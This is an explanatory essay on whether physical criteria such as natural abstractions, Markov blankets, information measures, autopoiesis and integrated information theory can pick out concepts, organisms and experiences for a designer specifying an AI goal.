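Human brains didn't learn from the internet, so they look like a more independent check. *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues) compared 630 models with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. More capable models were more similar to the brains. The correlation between capability and similarity was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models, but fell to 0.54 and 0.31 after a correction for model size. The correction matters because the study used the measure of overall shape that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated in larger networks.

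Even a perfect match between a model and a brain wouldn't settle the question, because people took the photographs and wrote the text that the models learned from. A model could come to resemble a brain by learning what brains produce.

### How much the observer chooses in thermodynamics

Temperature and entropy are the usual examples of concepts that any observer would find. But the value of entropy depends on a choice of coarse-graining. Ludwig Boltzmann's definition starts from the number of microstates, W, that share a given large-scale description, and the entropy is proportional to the logarithm of W. On the strip of ten cells, one can describe a microstate by its number of live cells, by the number in each half, or only by whether the total is odd or even. Here are the resulting entropies, in bits (log₂ W), for two microstates with five live cells:

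| Description | `#####.....` | `#.##..#.#.` |
|---|---|---|
| Number of live cells | 8.0 (W = 252) | 8.0 (W = 252) |
| Number in each half | 0 (W = 1) | 6.6 (W = 100) |
| Odd or even | 9.0 (W = 512) | 9.0 (W = 512) |

If the strip changes from the left-hand microstate to the right-hand one, entropy rises under the second description and stays the same under the other two.

This happens with real gases as well. Suppose someone removes a partition between two isotopes of neon at the same temperature and pressure. An observer who can distinguish the isotopes calculates that entropy rises as they mix, while one who can't distinguish them calculates no change. Each correctly predicts what their own instruments will show.

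Physicists also need an assumption about the early universe. The laws of mechanics work equally well backward in time, so the argument that entropy will probably be higher tomorrow also implies that it was probably higher yesterday. To avoid that conclusion about the past, physicists usually assume that the universe began in a state of extremely low entropy, which means the behavior of a gas in a box depends partly on a fact about the whole universe.

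These points count against the idea that one can derive the concepts of thermodynamics from the positions and velocities of molecules alone. They don't show that all groupings are equally good. Only some groupings have laws of their own, and the dynamics determine which, as the lumpability test showed for Markov chains. The assumption about the early universe is the same for everyone in this universe, so it gives observers no reason to disagree. The neon example does give them a reason, because the useful description depends on what an observer can measure.

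### Whether different systems need the same concepts

Harwood's forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because they have similar senses, surroundings, limits on memory and computation, and goals. A game on a board of 6 × 6 black and white pixels illustrates the role of goals. One player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. To play well with a short program, it needs the categories "top half" and "bottom half". Another player scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle, so it needs "rim" and "middle". A perfect board for the first player scores 18 out of 36 for the second, the same as a random board scores on average.

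One commenter replied that the natural abstraction hypothesis is about systems with broad abilities. In this view, each environment offers a discrete set of natural abstractions, and a weak or specialized system uses only some of them. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they developed concepts for both as their abilities grew. A system could reason without natural abstractions, but it would need vastly more computation or data. Other commenters pointed out that deaf-blind people learn ordinary concepts through touch, and that if both players shared one board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves.

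The pixel game is also a weak counterexample because its world has so little structure. Each round starts from a random board, and no pixel carries information about any other, so a natural latent has nothing to summarize and the players' categories have to come from their goals. In contrast, the parts of a pond or a frog do carry information about each other. Still, the commenter's reply makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since its defenders can attribute any failure to converge to a lack of ability. Some human categories may also be more like "top half" than like temperature. For example, people have a concept of money because of what they want to do with it.

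*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post from May 2026, takes a position in between. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast. But those shapes also depend on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, look quite different. The post suggests that concepts likewise converge under shared pressures. Nearly every learner faces pressure to compress its data, because computation takes resources, but other pressures are more local. An alien species might well share the concepts of arithmetic and solid objects with humans, but it would probably need to study human life to share the concept of a promise.

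In the comments, a reader raised a version of Goodman's problem. Colors that form a tight cluster when described by their red, green and blue components may not form one when described by hue, saturation and lightness. A concept based on clusters is therefore objective only if one way of describing things is privileged. Another reader answered that clusters aren't necessary. Dots drawn from two bell-shaped clouds and then smoothly distorted may show no clusters, but the shortest rule that generates them still uses two clouds.

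That answer depends on what counts as "shortest". A different smooth distortion would produce the same scatter from a single cloud, so the number of clouds depends on which distortions count as simple. The conditions for a natural latent depend less on such choices, because they stay the same when the states within each part are relabeled, but someone still has to choose the parts.

If concepts depend on shared pressures, a designer can still use those concepts. But the goal has to describe the right learner, including its senses, memory and aims, as a definition of "cruel" might. This makes the definition longer than Lewis hoped.

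### Separating a shared world from shared data

Most of the existing evidence can't distinguish the two explanations. A caption describes what a person noticed in the picture, so pictures and captions overlap by design. Models of materials don't use human language, but many of them learned from the same few databases, whose contents people chose.

A better experiment would vary the world and the data separately. The Game of Life makes this possible on a small scale. Experimenters could train some models on randomly chosen boards that follow Life's rule, and others on boards that follow a rule under which gliders fall apart. Within each world, some models would receive blurred pictures of the board, and others would receive only the number of live cells in each row and column. All the models would start from random weights, with several network designs and several goals among them.

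They would then test every model on the same new boards, presented in that model's own format. If the world causes the agreement, models from the same world should agree even when their kinds of data differ. If the data cause it, agreement should instead depend on the kind of data, even across different worlds. When measuring agreement, the experimenters would have to use small neighborhoods in a large collection and subtract the similarity that shuffled data produce.

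Researchers would also need a check that doesn't rely on agreement between models, since models can miss the same things. In the Game of Life, they can look for gliders, whose definition is known. For real data, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues propose astronomy in *The Platonic Universe*, since researchers can compare a model's representation of a galaxy with physical quantities that astronomers already use. In an earlier version of that work, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues found that agreement between models of galaxy images and spectra generally rose with model size.

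An equivalent test for organisms would use one model trained on camera recordings and another trained on sonar recordings. The recordings would come from randomly chosen places, with no captions and no person deciding what to record. Researchers could fit a probe for "alive" on the camera model, use unlabeled recordings to translate it into the sonar model's activations, and check whether it still separated live frogs from dead ones.

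## Can a physical criterion pick out organisms?

A probe for "alive" depends on what its model has learned about living things. Several researchers have instead tried to define living things, or individuals in general, by how influences pass between a system and its surroundings. Because these definitions don't specify any particular material, they could in principle cover the organism without DNA.

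Seven cases are useful for testing a physical criterion for organisms. Most biologists count a bacterium and a dormant spore (a cell that has shut down inside a tough coat) as alive, but not a candle flame or a hurricane. They disagree about whether viruses are alive, and about whether an ant colony or a lichen (a fungus living with algae) is one organism or many.

### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from the idea that a living thing has a boundary. Let μ stand for the states inside a system, η for the states outside it, and b for the states in between. Then b is a Markov blanket if

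p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) · p(μ | b)

This is the mediation condition for natural latents, with the boundary as the latent variable. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argues that a system will appear to act to preserve itself if it has a Markov blanket and its long-run averages converge. He writes that the surface of a cell may be a blanket, but a candle flame can't have one, because gas streaming off it destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once.

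Friston also holds that his criteria apply to almost every such system in the real world. Where forces act only over short distances, whatever lies between two distant regions forms a Markov blanket. Even an arbitrarily chosen region can have one. In a Game of Life where every cell starts live or dead at random, any square patch can be surrounded by a frame two cells wide. No cell in the frame has neighbors both in the patch and beyond the frame, so the frame's history is a Markov blanket between the two regions, whether the patch contains a glider, a computer or nothing.

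In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues objected that one must decide what is inside a Markov blanket before looking for it. Friston had simulated a soup of interacting particles, labeled the eight most strongly coupled ones "internal", and then traced their connections to find the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that he chose the number of internal particles arbitrarily and counted electrochemical influences but ignored mechanical ones.

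They also show that a blanket can put an organism's boundary in the wrong place. In a network of causes, a variable's blanket consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Suppose a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, which makes neurons in the spine fire and the leg kick. The brain can also make those neurons fire. If the brain's command is the internal state, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, because they are its effect. The blanket also includes the hammer, because it is another cause of their firing. Anyone who knows that the neurons fired without a tap can infer that the brain sent a command. The patient's boundary then includes the doctor's hammer. Treating the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help, because the blanket then includes anything else that could move the leg.

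Adding detail to the network also moves the blanket, so Bruineberg and colleagues regard the blanket as part of the scientist's model rather than the system being modelled. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) reply in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* that the two readings lie on a continuum. A designer needs correct classifications more than an answer about whether blankets are real, but the dependence on the network is still a problem because a microstate doesn't include a network.

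Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, present an algorithm that removes some of the need to choose the inside by hand. It labels each small element of a system as internal, boundary or surroundings, and selects the division that makes the overall behavior simplest. In their tests it correctly labeled the parts of a burning fuse and of a simulated cell. Because the labels can change over time, a blanket can travel through matter, as the edge of a flame does. Beck and Ramstead call it a "false impression" that flames lack blankets, so the improved method includes flames, which Friston had excluded. They accept that a blanket shows only one possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts.

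The approach also defines types. Two objects belong to the same type if their boundaries behave the same way statistically, whatever is inside, so a mechanical frog whose exterior behaved just like a real frog's would count as a frog.

One response is to require that an organism maintain its boundary as well as have one. According to *Mortal Computation* (2023), a cell maintains its blanket while a campfire does not, since rain puts the fire out. But a fire can also kill a frog, so the test has to be whether the thing acts to prevent its own destruction, not whether its surroundings can destroy it. Having a blanket doesn't settle whether it acts this way.

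### Information carried into the future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, look for individuals without relying on membranes. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. Let S be the state of a system, E the state of its environment, and n the time step. I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The three measures are:

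- organismal individuality, A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), which is how well the system's present predicts its future;
- colonial individuality, A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), which is what the system's present adds for someone who already knows the environment;
- environmental determination, nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), which is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

A system with one bit of state shows how they differ. In the first three rows below, the environment is a fair coin flipped at every step. In the last row, the environment never changes.

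| What the system does | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its own state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| copies the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| switches state whenever the coin lands heads | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| matches an environment that never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row describes a scratch on a stone as well as it describes a gene. Krakauer and colleagues say that a system with the lowest possible nC is insensitive to its environment and not really adaptive. Excluding such systems would rule out the stone, but it would also rule out a spore while it responds to nothing.

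The measures for organisms and colonies never fall when the system grows, so a pond always scores at least as high as any frog in it. Each scratched stone added to a collection, for example, adds one bit to the information the collection carries into the future. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that the measures therefore can't locate the boundaries between individuals without an added penalty for size. The designer would have to choose that penalty, and a different choice could make the criterion pick out the pond or a cell instead of the frog.

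The match between the measures and biology is also loose. In a preprint with the same title, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) expected single organisms to score high on A and colonies to score high on A* − A. The 2020 version instead assigns A to colonies and A* to organisms, and the mathematics does not require either version's choice.

Researchers have since applied the approach to real and modeled populations. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* counts a group of species as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding anything to it makes the prediction worse. *Community First Theory* (2026) studies genetically identical cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond creature, and places the population partway between a society and an organism. These results may be useful in ecology,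 but for a designer who wants to count organisms, they add candidates at every scale without indicating which scale to use.

### Information needed for survival

A bird that has hidden food for the winter carries information about the forest that it needs to stay alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turn this into a measure that applies to any physical system:

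1. Start with a probability distribution over systems and their surroundings, such as birds in forests, and let it run for a time τ.
2. Start again, but first break the link between the two by pairing each system with surroundings drawn at random.
3. Compare how intact the systems are at the end of the two runs.

They measure intactness by low entropy, so the value of the information is

ΔV = S(scrambled) − S(actual)

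where S is the entropy of the system's state at time τ. Birds moved to random forests can't find their food, and after a year more of them have died and decayed, so ΔV is large. Rocks moved to other fields are no more likely to crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean is much the same an hour later. ΔV is low for both.

The method can also separate useful information from the rest. In a worked example, food is in one of five places arranged in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which one, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. But the agent can reach any of the three central places immediately, so it doesn't need to tell them apart, and only 1.37 bits matter to its survival. Scrambling all the information raises the agent's final entropy by about 22.1 bits.

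Of the proposals so far, only this one excludes the hurricane for a plausible reason. But someone has to divide the world into system and surroundings, pick τ, and supply the starting distribution. A single pond has one microstate and no distribution, which was also a problem for natural latents. Low entropy is also only a rough proxy for being alive, since a dead frog in a freezer keeps it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so the measure doesn't show whether a system has kept its identity. They suggest that high semantic information is necessary for life but perhaps not sufficient.

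### Self-production in the Game of Life

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. Under their definition, a network of processes must produce the components that keep those processes going (the closure condition), and the components must mark the network off from its surroundings (the boundary condition). In Varela's computer model, which *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) reconstructs, a catalyst turns pairs of particles into links. The links join into a membrane that keeps the catalyst in, and the catalyst produces new links when the membrane breaks.

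Randall Beer applied the two conditions to the Game of Life, where every process is known. At each tick, two of a glider's five live cells die and two new ones are born, and the glider's other cells cause each birth. By the fourth tick, all five original cells have died at least once, yet the glider has returned to its original shape, which makes it a small example of the closure condition. The dead cells around the glider separate it from the rest of the board. Whether they stay dead or come alive depends on how many live cells they touch, so the glider's own activity also maintains its edge.

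*Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that gliders, blinkers (rows of three live cells that keep turning) and blocks all meet both conditions. A block is a two-by-two square of live cells, each of which stays live because it has three live neighbors. Nothing in a block ever needs replacing, and the pattern responds only when something hits it. The same study takes as a working hypothesis that every stable, repeating or traveling pattern in Life is autopoietic. If so, the definition amounts to little more than persistence there, and it includes far more than anyone would want to protect.

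Unlike blocks, real cells have parts that decay, and the cells have to use energy to rebuild them. A designer could add this as a condition, but Life has no energy or decay, so the condition can't be tested there.

### The seven cases compared

The table applies each proposal to the test cases. An asterisk marks a verdict given by the people who made the proposal. The other verdicts are what the definitions seem to imply.

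| Case | Markov blanket | Individuality | Semantic information | Autopoiesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | yes* | yes, as colonial* | high* | yes* |
| Dormant spore | yes | only in the way a stone is | low while dormant | no, production has stopped |
| Candle flame | no* (Friston), yes* (Beck and Ramstead) | driven by its surroundings | low | no, it builds no boundary |
| Hurricane | yes | driven by its surroundings | low* | no, it builds no boundary |
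| Virus | yes | yes, in groups* | low outside a host | no, the host makes its parts |
| Ant colony | yes, and so has each ant | yes, and so is each ant* | high | doubtful, it has no clear edge |
| Lichen | yes, and so has each partner | yes, and so is each partner | depends on where the system ends | each cell yes, the whole doubtful |

Biologists largely agree about the first four cases, but no column classifies all four correctly. The blanket criterion wrongly includes the hurricane. The individuality measures put vortices in the "driven" class, but a hurricane's strength and position predict their own values an hour later very well, so by the formula it should also score high on A*. Semantic information and autopoiesis do best, but both exclude the spore.

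The spore's low semantic information score depends on the choice of τ, so changing τ may fix the problem. A spore that can detect water and food will germinate only in a good place. Over a period long enough to include germination, scrambling the signals it receives would lower its chances of survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the timescale that makes the measure largest, which would count the spore as an organism and still exclude the stone. It would also count any machine that needs information to keep itself running, and people may disagree about whether that is a mistake.

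The disputed cases are harder to use as tests. Every proposal that treats an ant colony as an organism also treats each ant as one, so a goal that counts organisms would need another rule to avoid counting the same ants twice.

### A frog without ancestors

All four proposals rely on what a thing is doing now or over a short period. Two philosophical arguments conclude that no formula based only on this can be enough to pick out organisms.

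Michael Ghiselin in 1974 and David Hull in 1978 argued that a species is a lineage, a single branch of the tree of life with a beginning and an end, and not a class of similar things. Hull argued that if animals evolved that resembled an extinct pterodactyl species in every way except their origin, they would still be a new species. On this view, belonging to a species is like belonging to a family in that it requires the right ancestors, and resemblance alone is not enough.

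In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined an extreme case in which lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him, and by coincidence rearranges the matter of a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. He asked whether this Swampman could mean anything by its words, but the case can also be applied to species. If lightning assembled a perfect copy of a common frog, the copy would have no parents, so by the lineage view it would not be a common frog.

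The other argument concerns functions. Ruth Millikan holds that a part's function is what its ancestors did that got them copied. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a similar account of what a frog perceives, in which a small black spot means "fly" to a frog because snapping at such spots fed its ancestors. The lightning frog's heart has no ancestors, so on Millikan's account it has no function and can't malfunction. If an organism is by definition something whose parts have functions, the lightning frog isn't one.

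On either argument, the lightning frog is like the forged El Greco in that no function of its present microstate can distinguish it from a real frog.

It is less clear that a function of the whole world's present microstate must fail. Mechanics works equally well backward in time, so in a universe that follows it exactly, the complete present state determines the past. The light from the lightning strike, for instance, is still traveling outward. In the Game of Life, however, the present board does not determine the past. A block on an otherwise empty board may have been a block at the last tick or three live cells in an L, because the rule fills in the missing corner. So no function of the present board, however large the board is, can pick out blocks that are more than one tick old. In our universe such a function may exist, but it would have to depend on traces scattered across light-years.

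How much this should trouble a designer depends on the goal. Descent may well matter to someone who wants to preserve a particular species, but someone who wants to protect living things would probably protect the lightning frog too, since it breathes, eats and can be hurt. Kolchinsky and Wolpert similarly reject definitions based on the past because they don't apply to newly designed organisms or the first protocells. Physiologists also got far without any theory of selection, and William Harvey had worked out what the heart does by 1628. Millikan can answer that people also recognized water long before they knew its composition. That defends her account of what functions are, but it doesn't show that a goal about organisms has to mention functions.

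### What a goal over histories costs

Letting the goal take whole histories as input, which the definition of a physical goal already allows, fixes this problem. The goal can then check whether a frog came from other frogs. This restores the argument from supervenience that a suitable goal exists, but it has a drawback.

There are far more possible histories than states. The strip of ten cells has 1,024 states, but if any state can follow any other, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories of 100 ticks. Nobody has a record of the history of life, so a system would have to infer ancestry from present evidence such as DNA, and the lightning frog has ordinary frog DNA. In practice, a goal over histories would classify the two frogs correctly only if someone had seen the lightning frog form.

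The goal also needs a physical definition of descent. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) offers one for cellular automata such as the Game of Life. No measure of contents can distinguish two exact copies, but the copies differ in what affects them. The test for whether a later region descends from an earlier one is therefore to change the earlier region's contents and run the automaton forward. For at least three quarters of all possible changes, the later region's contents must be enough to recover the change to within a few bits. A short program must also be able to locate the later region, which rules out a "descendant" assembled cell by cell from wherever the information ended up.

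This definition classifies copies sensibly. Swampman isn't Davidson's descendant, because his form was a coincidence and changes to Davidson before the lightning struck would not have appeared in him. If a machine scanned a frog and built a replica, changes to the frog before the scan would appear in the replica, so it would count as the frog's descendant.

However, a pattern can have descendants without being alive. Under the parity rule, a cell is live at the next tick if an odd number of its four nearest neighbors are live now. Doubrovinski proves that a square parent q cells wide splits into four separate individuals by time q under this rule. But the rule copies every pattern, including a random scatter of cells, so everything in that world has offspring.

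Doubrovinski also proves that two systems with identical histories can contain different individuals, because the definition depends on what would have happened after a change. Applying a goal over histories therefore requires the laws of the world as well as the record. If the designer has the wrong laws, even a complete and accurate history can give the wrong family tree.

### Kinds with blurred edges

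Richard Boyd proposed a less demanding account of biological kinds, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Common frogs share smooth skin, long hind legs and a tadpole stage, and they keep sharing them because they interbreed, develop in similar ways and face similar conditions. No single property is necessary, so a frog born with three legs is still a frog. The lightning frog has the whole cluster except the ancestry.

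The mechanism distinguishes such a kind from an arbitrary list. It also makes the kind projectible, which Kim thought jade was not. Krakauer and colleagues relate their nested individuals to the similar idea that individuals are hierarchies of properties that regulate themselves.

On Boyd's account, borderline cases are a fact about the world. A virus has some of the properties of living things without the others, so there may be no correct answer to whether it is alive. As with Wallace's blurred patterns, a physical goal has to return a number anyway. The designer could use degrees, giving a bacterium 1 and a virus something less, but the total would depend heavily on the value chosen for a virus, and the difference is too vague for biologists to settle. By common estimates, the Earth has roughly 10³¹ virus particles and 10³⁰ bacteria. If each virus counts for a tenth of a bacterium, viruses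 contribute as much to the total as bacteria do, and if each counts for half, they contribute five times as much.

### The share of matter in the form of an organism

Tegmark's candidate goal can be written as

F = (mass of matter in the form of organism K) / (mass of all matter)

The denominator is physics. The numerator requires the designer to specify which organisms belong to K and which matter belongs to each of them.

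For humans, even the second task is difficult. Krakauer and colleagues cite a count of 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes in a body, which means only 45% of the cells are human. The microbes are much smaller, so their share of the body's mass is far lower, but the designer would still have to decide whether they count as part of the person, and whether the food in the stomach and the air in the lungs do.

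*E. coli* is a better case, since it is a single cell with a membrane. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that for every way to arrange the atoms of one bacterium into a living *E. coli*, there are about 2⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to arrange them in total. This number measures how small the set of living arrangements is, not how long its definition would be, so a short definition is still possible. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert call identifying the set incredibly challenging, and they chose entropy as their measure partly to avoid doing so.

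None of the four proposals supplies the missing criterion. Semantic information and autopoiesis may help to separate a living cell from a dead one, but not *E. coli* from other bacteria. Beck and Ramstead's types could separate *E. coli* from other bacteria, but only by how the boundary behaves in a given environment. A designer could instead compare each cell's DNA with a reference genome and accept any cell within a set distance, which is close to what laboratories do. This test would exclude the lightning copy only if the designer added a rule about ancestry, and Tegmark's phrase "in the form of" suggests that he wouldn't want one. The test would also include dead cells with intact DNA unless the designer added a test for life.

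Tegmark is therefore probably right that a rigorous definition is possible, in the sense that someone could stipulate a distance, a test for life and a rule for what is inside the cell. Different choices would give slightly different functions. These functions would agree about nearly every *E. coli* now alive, but no biological fact makes one of them the correct reading of "matter in the form of *E. coli*".

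## Can a physical criterion pick out experiences?

Biologists agree on whether many things are alive, and those cases can show when a criterion for organisms is wrong. There is no comparable set of agreed cases for experiences, because each person observes only their own and has to infer other people's from what they say and do. Tegmark's candidate goal about the amount of consciousness relies on Tononi's integrated information theory, which is meant to compute that amount from physical structure alone.

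### From a table of probabilities to an amount

Integrated information theory starts from features that its defenders think every experience has, such as being a single whole with definite limits, and looks for physical systems with matching features. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version. The theory's input is a table of the probabilities of each possible next state, for every state a system could be in. The table describes what would happen if someone put the system into each state, so it covers states the system never enters by itself.

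Take two units, A and B, each of which is on or off. At every tick, each copies the state the other was in. Suppose A is now on and B is off. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Measure how strongly the present state fixes the next one. The next state is certain to be "A off, B on". If all four present states were equally likely, it would have a probability of ¼. The theory multiplies the actual probability by the logarithm of its ratio to chance, which gives 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2. The same calculation for the previous state also gives 2.
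2. Cut connections, replace them with noise, and see how much of this is lost. Cutting one connection loses 1, and cutting both loses 2. The theory looks for the cut with the smallest loss per connection. Here the two are equal, and a rule for ties selects the larger total, so the system's integrated information, φₛ, is 2.
3. Compare φₛ for all overlapping sets of units. A alone scores zero because its present state has no effect on its own next state, and so does B. The pair has the highest score, so the theory treats it as one conscious thing.
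4. Add up what the parts do. A's state fixes what B was and what B will be, which is worth 1. These two facts also agree about B, and this overlap is worth another 1. B's state does the same for A. The total, Φ, is 4, and the theory takes this as the quantity of consciousness.

If A affected B but B did not affect A, some cut would lose nothing and φₛ would be zero. The step that compares overlapping sets can also exclude units that are connected to the rest. In a noisy three-unit example in the published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, one unit alone scores 0.04, a pair that contains it scores 0.17, and all three together score 0.13. The third unit is excluded because the pair scores highest.

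A network's Φ depends far more on its wiring than on its size. Albantakis and colleagues compare several six-unit networks in the same state. A ring in which each unit copies its neighbor has a Φ of 7.65, while a lattice with more varied connections has a Φ of 6,747. The lattice's Φ is higher because its parts jointly fix one another's states in many overlapping ways.

The rule about overlapping sets solves a problem for a designer that the measures of individuality left open. A pond and a frog in it can't both count, because only the set with the highest φₛ does. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that every bit of matter then belongs to exactly one conscious region at any time, though nearly all these regions have almost no content. Applying the rule takes a lot of computation, since even 100 units form about 10³⁰ sets.

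### Grids that outscore brains

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calculated Φ, under an earlier definition, for a system that only does simple arithmetic. The system holds a set of numbers and at each step replaces each one with a weighted sum of all of them. CD and DVD players do similar arithmetic to correct errors. Aaronson chose the weights so that any cut through the system destroys a great deal of information. Φ then equals half the information the system can hold. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, which Aaronson thought existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

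Pautz (2015) points out in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* that, on this theory, a very simple grid with ten times the Φ of someone's brain has ten times their "amount" of consciousness.

Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further, holding that even a flat square grid of XOR gates is conscious (an XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1). Φ for such a grid grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, but for gates in a single line it stays tiny however long the line is. Tononi argued that common sense had also been wrong about the Sun going around the Earth, and that a theory should be tested against established facts. One such fact is that removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, even though it has about 69 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex has only 16 billion.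 The theory can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another.

Aaronson replied that people need clear cases to know what a word like "consciousness" refers to. If a new thermometer showed boiling water as colder than ice, nobody would conclude that boiling water is cold. He also objected that the cerebellum might have an experience of its own that the person knows nothing about. People dismiss that idea for the same sort of reason they dismiss conscious grids, so Tononi can't count one judgment as evidence and ignore the other.

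The two sides have no agreed way to check who is right about the grid, and a designer who wants to track what people mean by "experience" can rely only on the clear cases.

Barrett and colleagues try to weaken the objection. A grid whose gates are all off can have an unlimited Φ, but according to the theory it would have only an unchanging experience of empty space, with no sense of time. They suggest describing consciousness with several quantities, such as the average of Φ over time, how much the contents of experience vary, and how complex they are. An idle grid would score high only on average Φ. This makes the theory more believable, but a designer who needs one number would have to decide how to weigh the quantities. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that the theory can capture the capacity for suffering, so it would help little with a goal about pain.

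### Whether real systems have a value of Φ

The two copying units come with a complete table of probabilities. In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019), Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano argued that physical systems in general don't supply what the calculation needs. They were criticizing the previous version of the theory, but Barrett and colleagues make the same case against the current one.

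The theory requires a search over every way of dividing a system into units, states and time steps, and each division needs its own table. In the altered version of the four-state Markov chain, for example, the chance of moving from class A to class B was 0.3 or 0.45, depending on the system's past. A table that lists only present states can give only one number for this move, and the chain doesn't determine which. Weighting the two states in class A equally gives 0.4, but that weighting is a stipulation. Barrett and Mediano considered assuming that all past histories are equally likely, and found that the answer doesn't always converge as the histories get longer.

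Brains, as usually described, have this kind of memory. Continuous quantities are a further problem, because the theory treats all states as equally likely beforehand, and no probability distribution does that for a quantity with no upper or lower limit. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has computed Φ for a realistic model of any physical system. They leave open whether a revised formula could fix this. Until someone finds one, Tegmark's candidate is not a function of the microstate.

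### What experiments on brains can test

Researchers have instead used measures inspired by the theory. For the most successful one, they stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The score is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors use it to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues call it a proxy for Φ rather than an approximation, because nobody can put a limit on how far the two might differ. The results also fit other theories.

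Global workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) compares this theory with integrated information theory in an experiment that supporters of both helped to design. The predictions and the criteria for failure were set in advance, and researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analyzed the data.

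The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded 120 of them with functional MRI, 102 with magnetoencephalography, and 34 with electrodes already inside their skulls for the treatment of epilepsy. The electrodes gave these main results:

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
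| Where is information about the picture? | Predicted the back of the cortex. Decoders there told faces from objects with over 95% accuracy and also found which way a face was turned. | Predicted the prefrontal cortex. Decoders told faces from objects with about 70% accuracy but couldn't find which way a face was turned. |
| How long does the activity last? | Predicted as long as the picture. 25 of 657 electrodes showed this. | Predicted a burst when the picture appears and another when it goes. None of 655 electrodes showed this. |
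| Which areas synchronize? | Predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex. It was brief and at the wrong frequencies. | Predicted brief synchrony with prefrontal areas. The agreed measure found none, but an exploratory one did. |

Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing synchrony as the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, though only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas where they looked for it. The most serious problem for global workspace theory was the missing burst when the picture disappeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have since published a plan to test both theories in mice and non-human primates (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

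None of this tested the formula for Φ. The predictions were about which parts of the brain are involved, and Ferrante and colleagues note that a theory's supporters could change their minds about that and keep the mathematics.

### Same behavior, different score

Adrien Doerig and three colleagues argued in 2019 that no experiment of this sort could confirm the formula. Their unfolding argument relies on the fact that any network with loops can be replaced, for a fixed number of ticks, by one without loops that behaves identically. The builder makes one copy of every unit for each tick and connects each layer only to the next, so a three-unit network running for eight ticks becomes 24 units. Without loops φₛ is zero, so the theory implies that the new network as a whole has no experience. But the new network gives the same answers as the original to every question, including questions about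 what it sees and feels. If experimenters have to rely on such answers, they will get the same data from both networks, even though the theory implies that one has experience and the other doesn't. Doerig and colleagues concluded that the theory is either false or untestable.

Albantakis and colleagues accept the fact about networks. They give an example of three devices that each count eight coins and then open a gate. The devices have three units each and step through matching sequences of states, but one has a Φ of 21.01, another has 3.64, and the last splits into two separate systems with very little Φ. They think the devices should differ in this way, because in their view consciousness depends on what a system is and not on what it does.

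Defenders can add that researchers should test the theory on humans, whose reports nobody seriously doubts, and then extend it to other systems. Science often proceeds this way, but the approach requires human evidence that favors this formula over its rivals. So far, the evidence fits several theories about equally well.

### Experiences as computations

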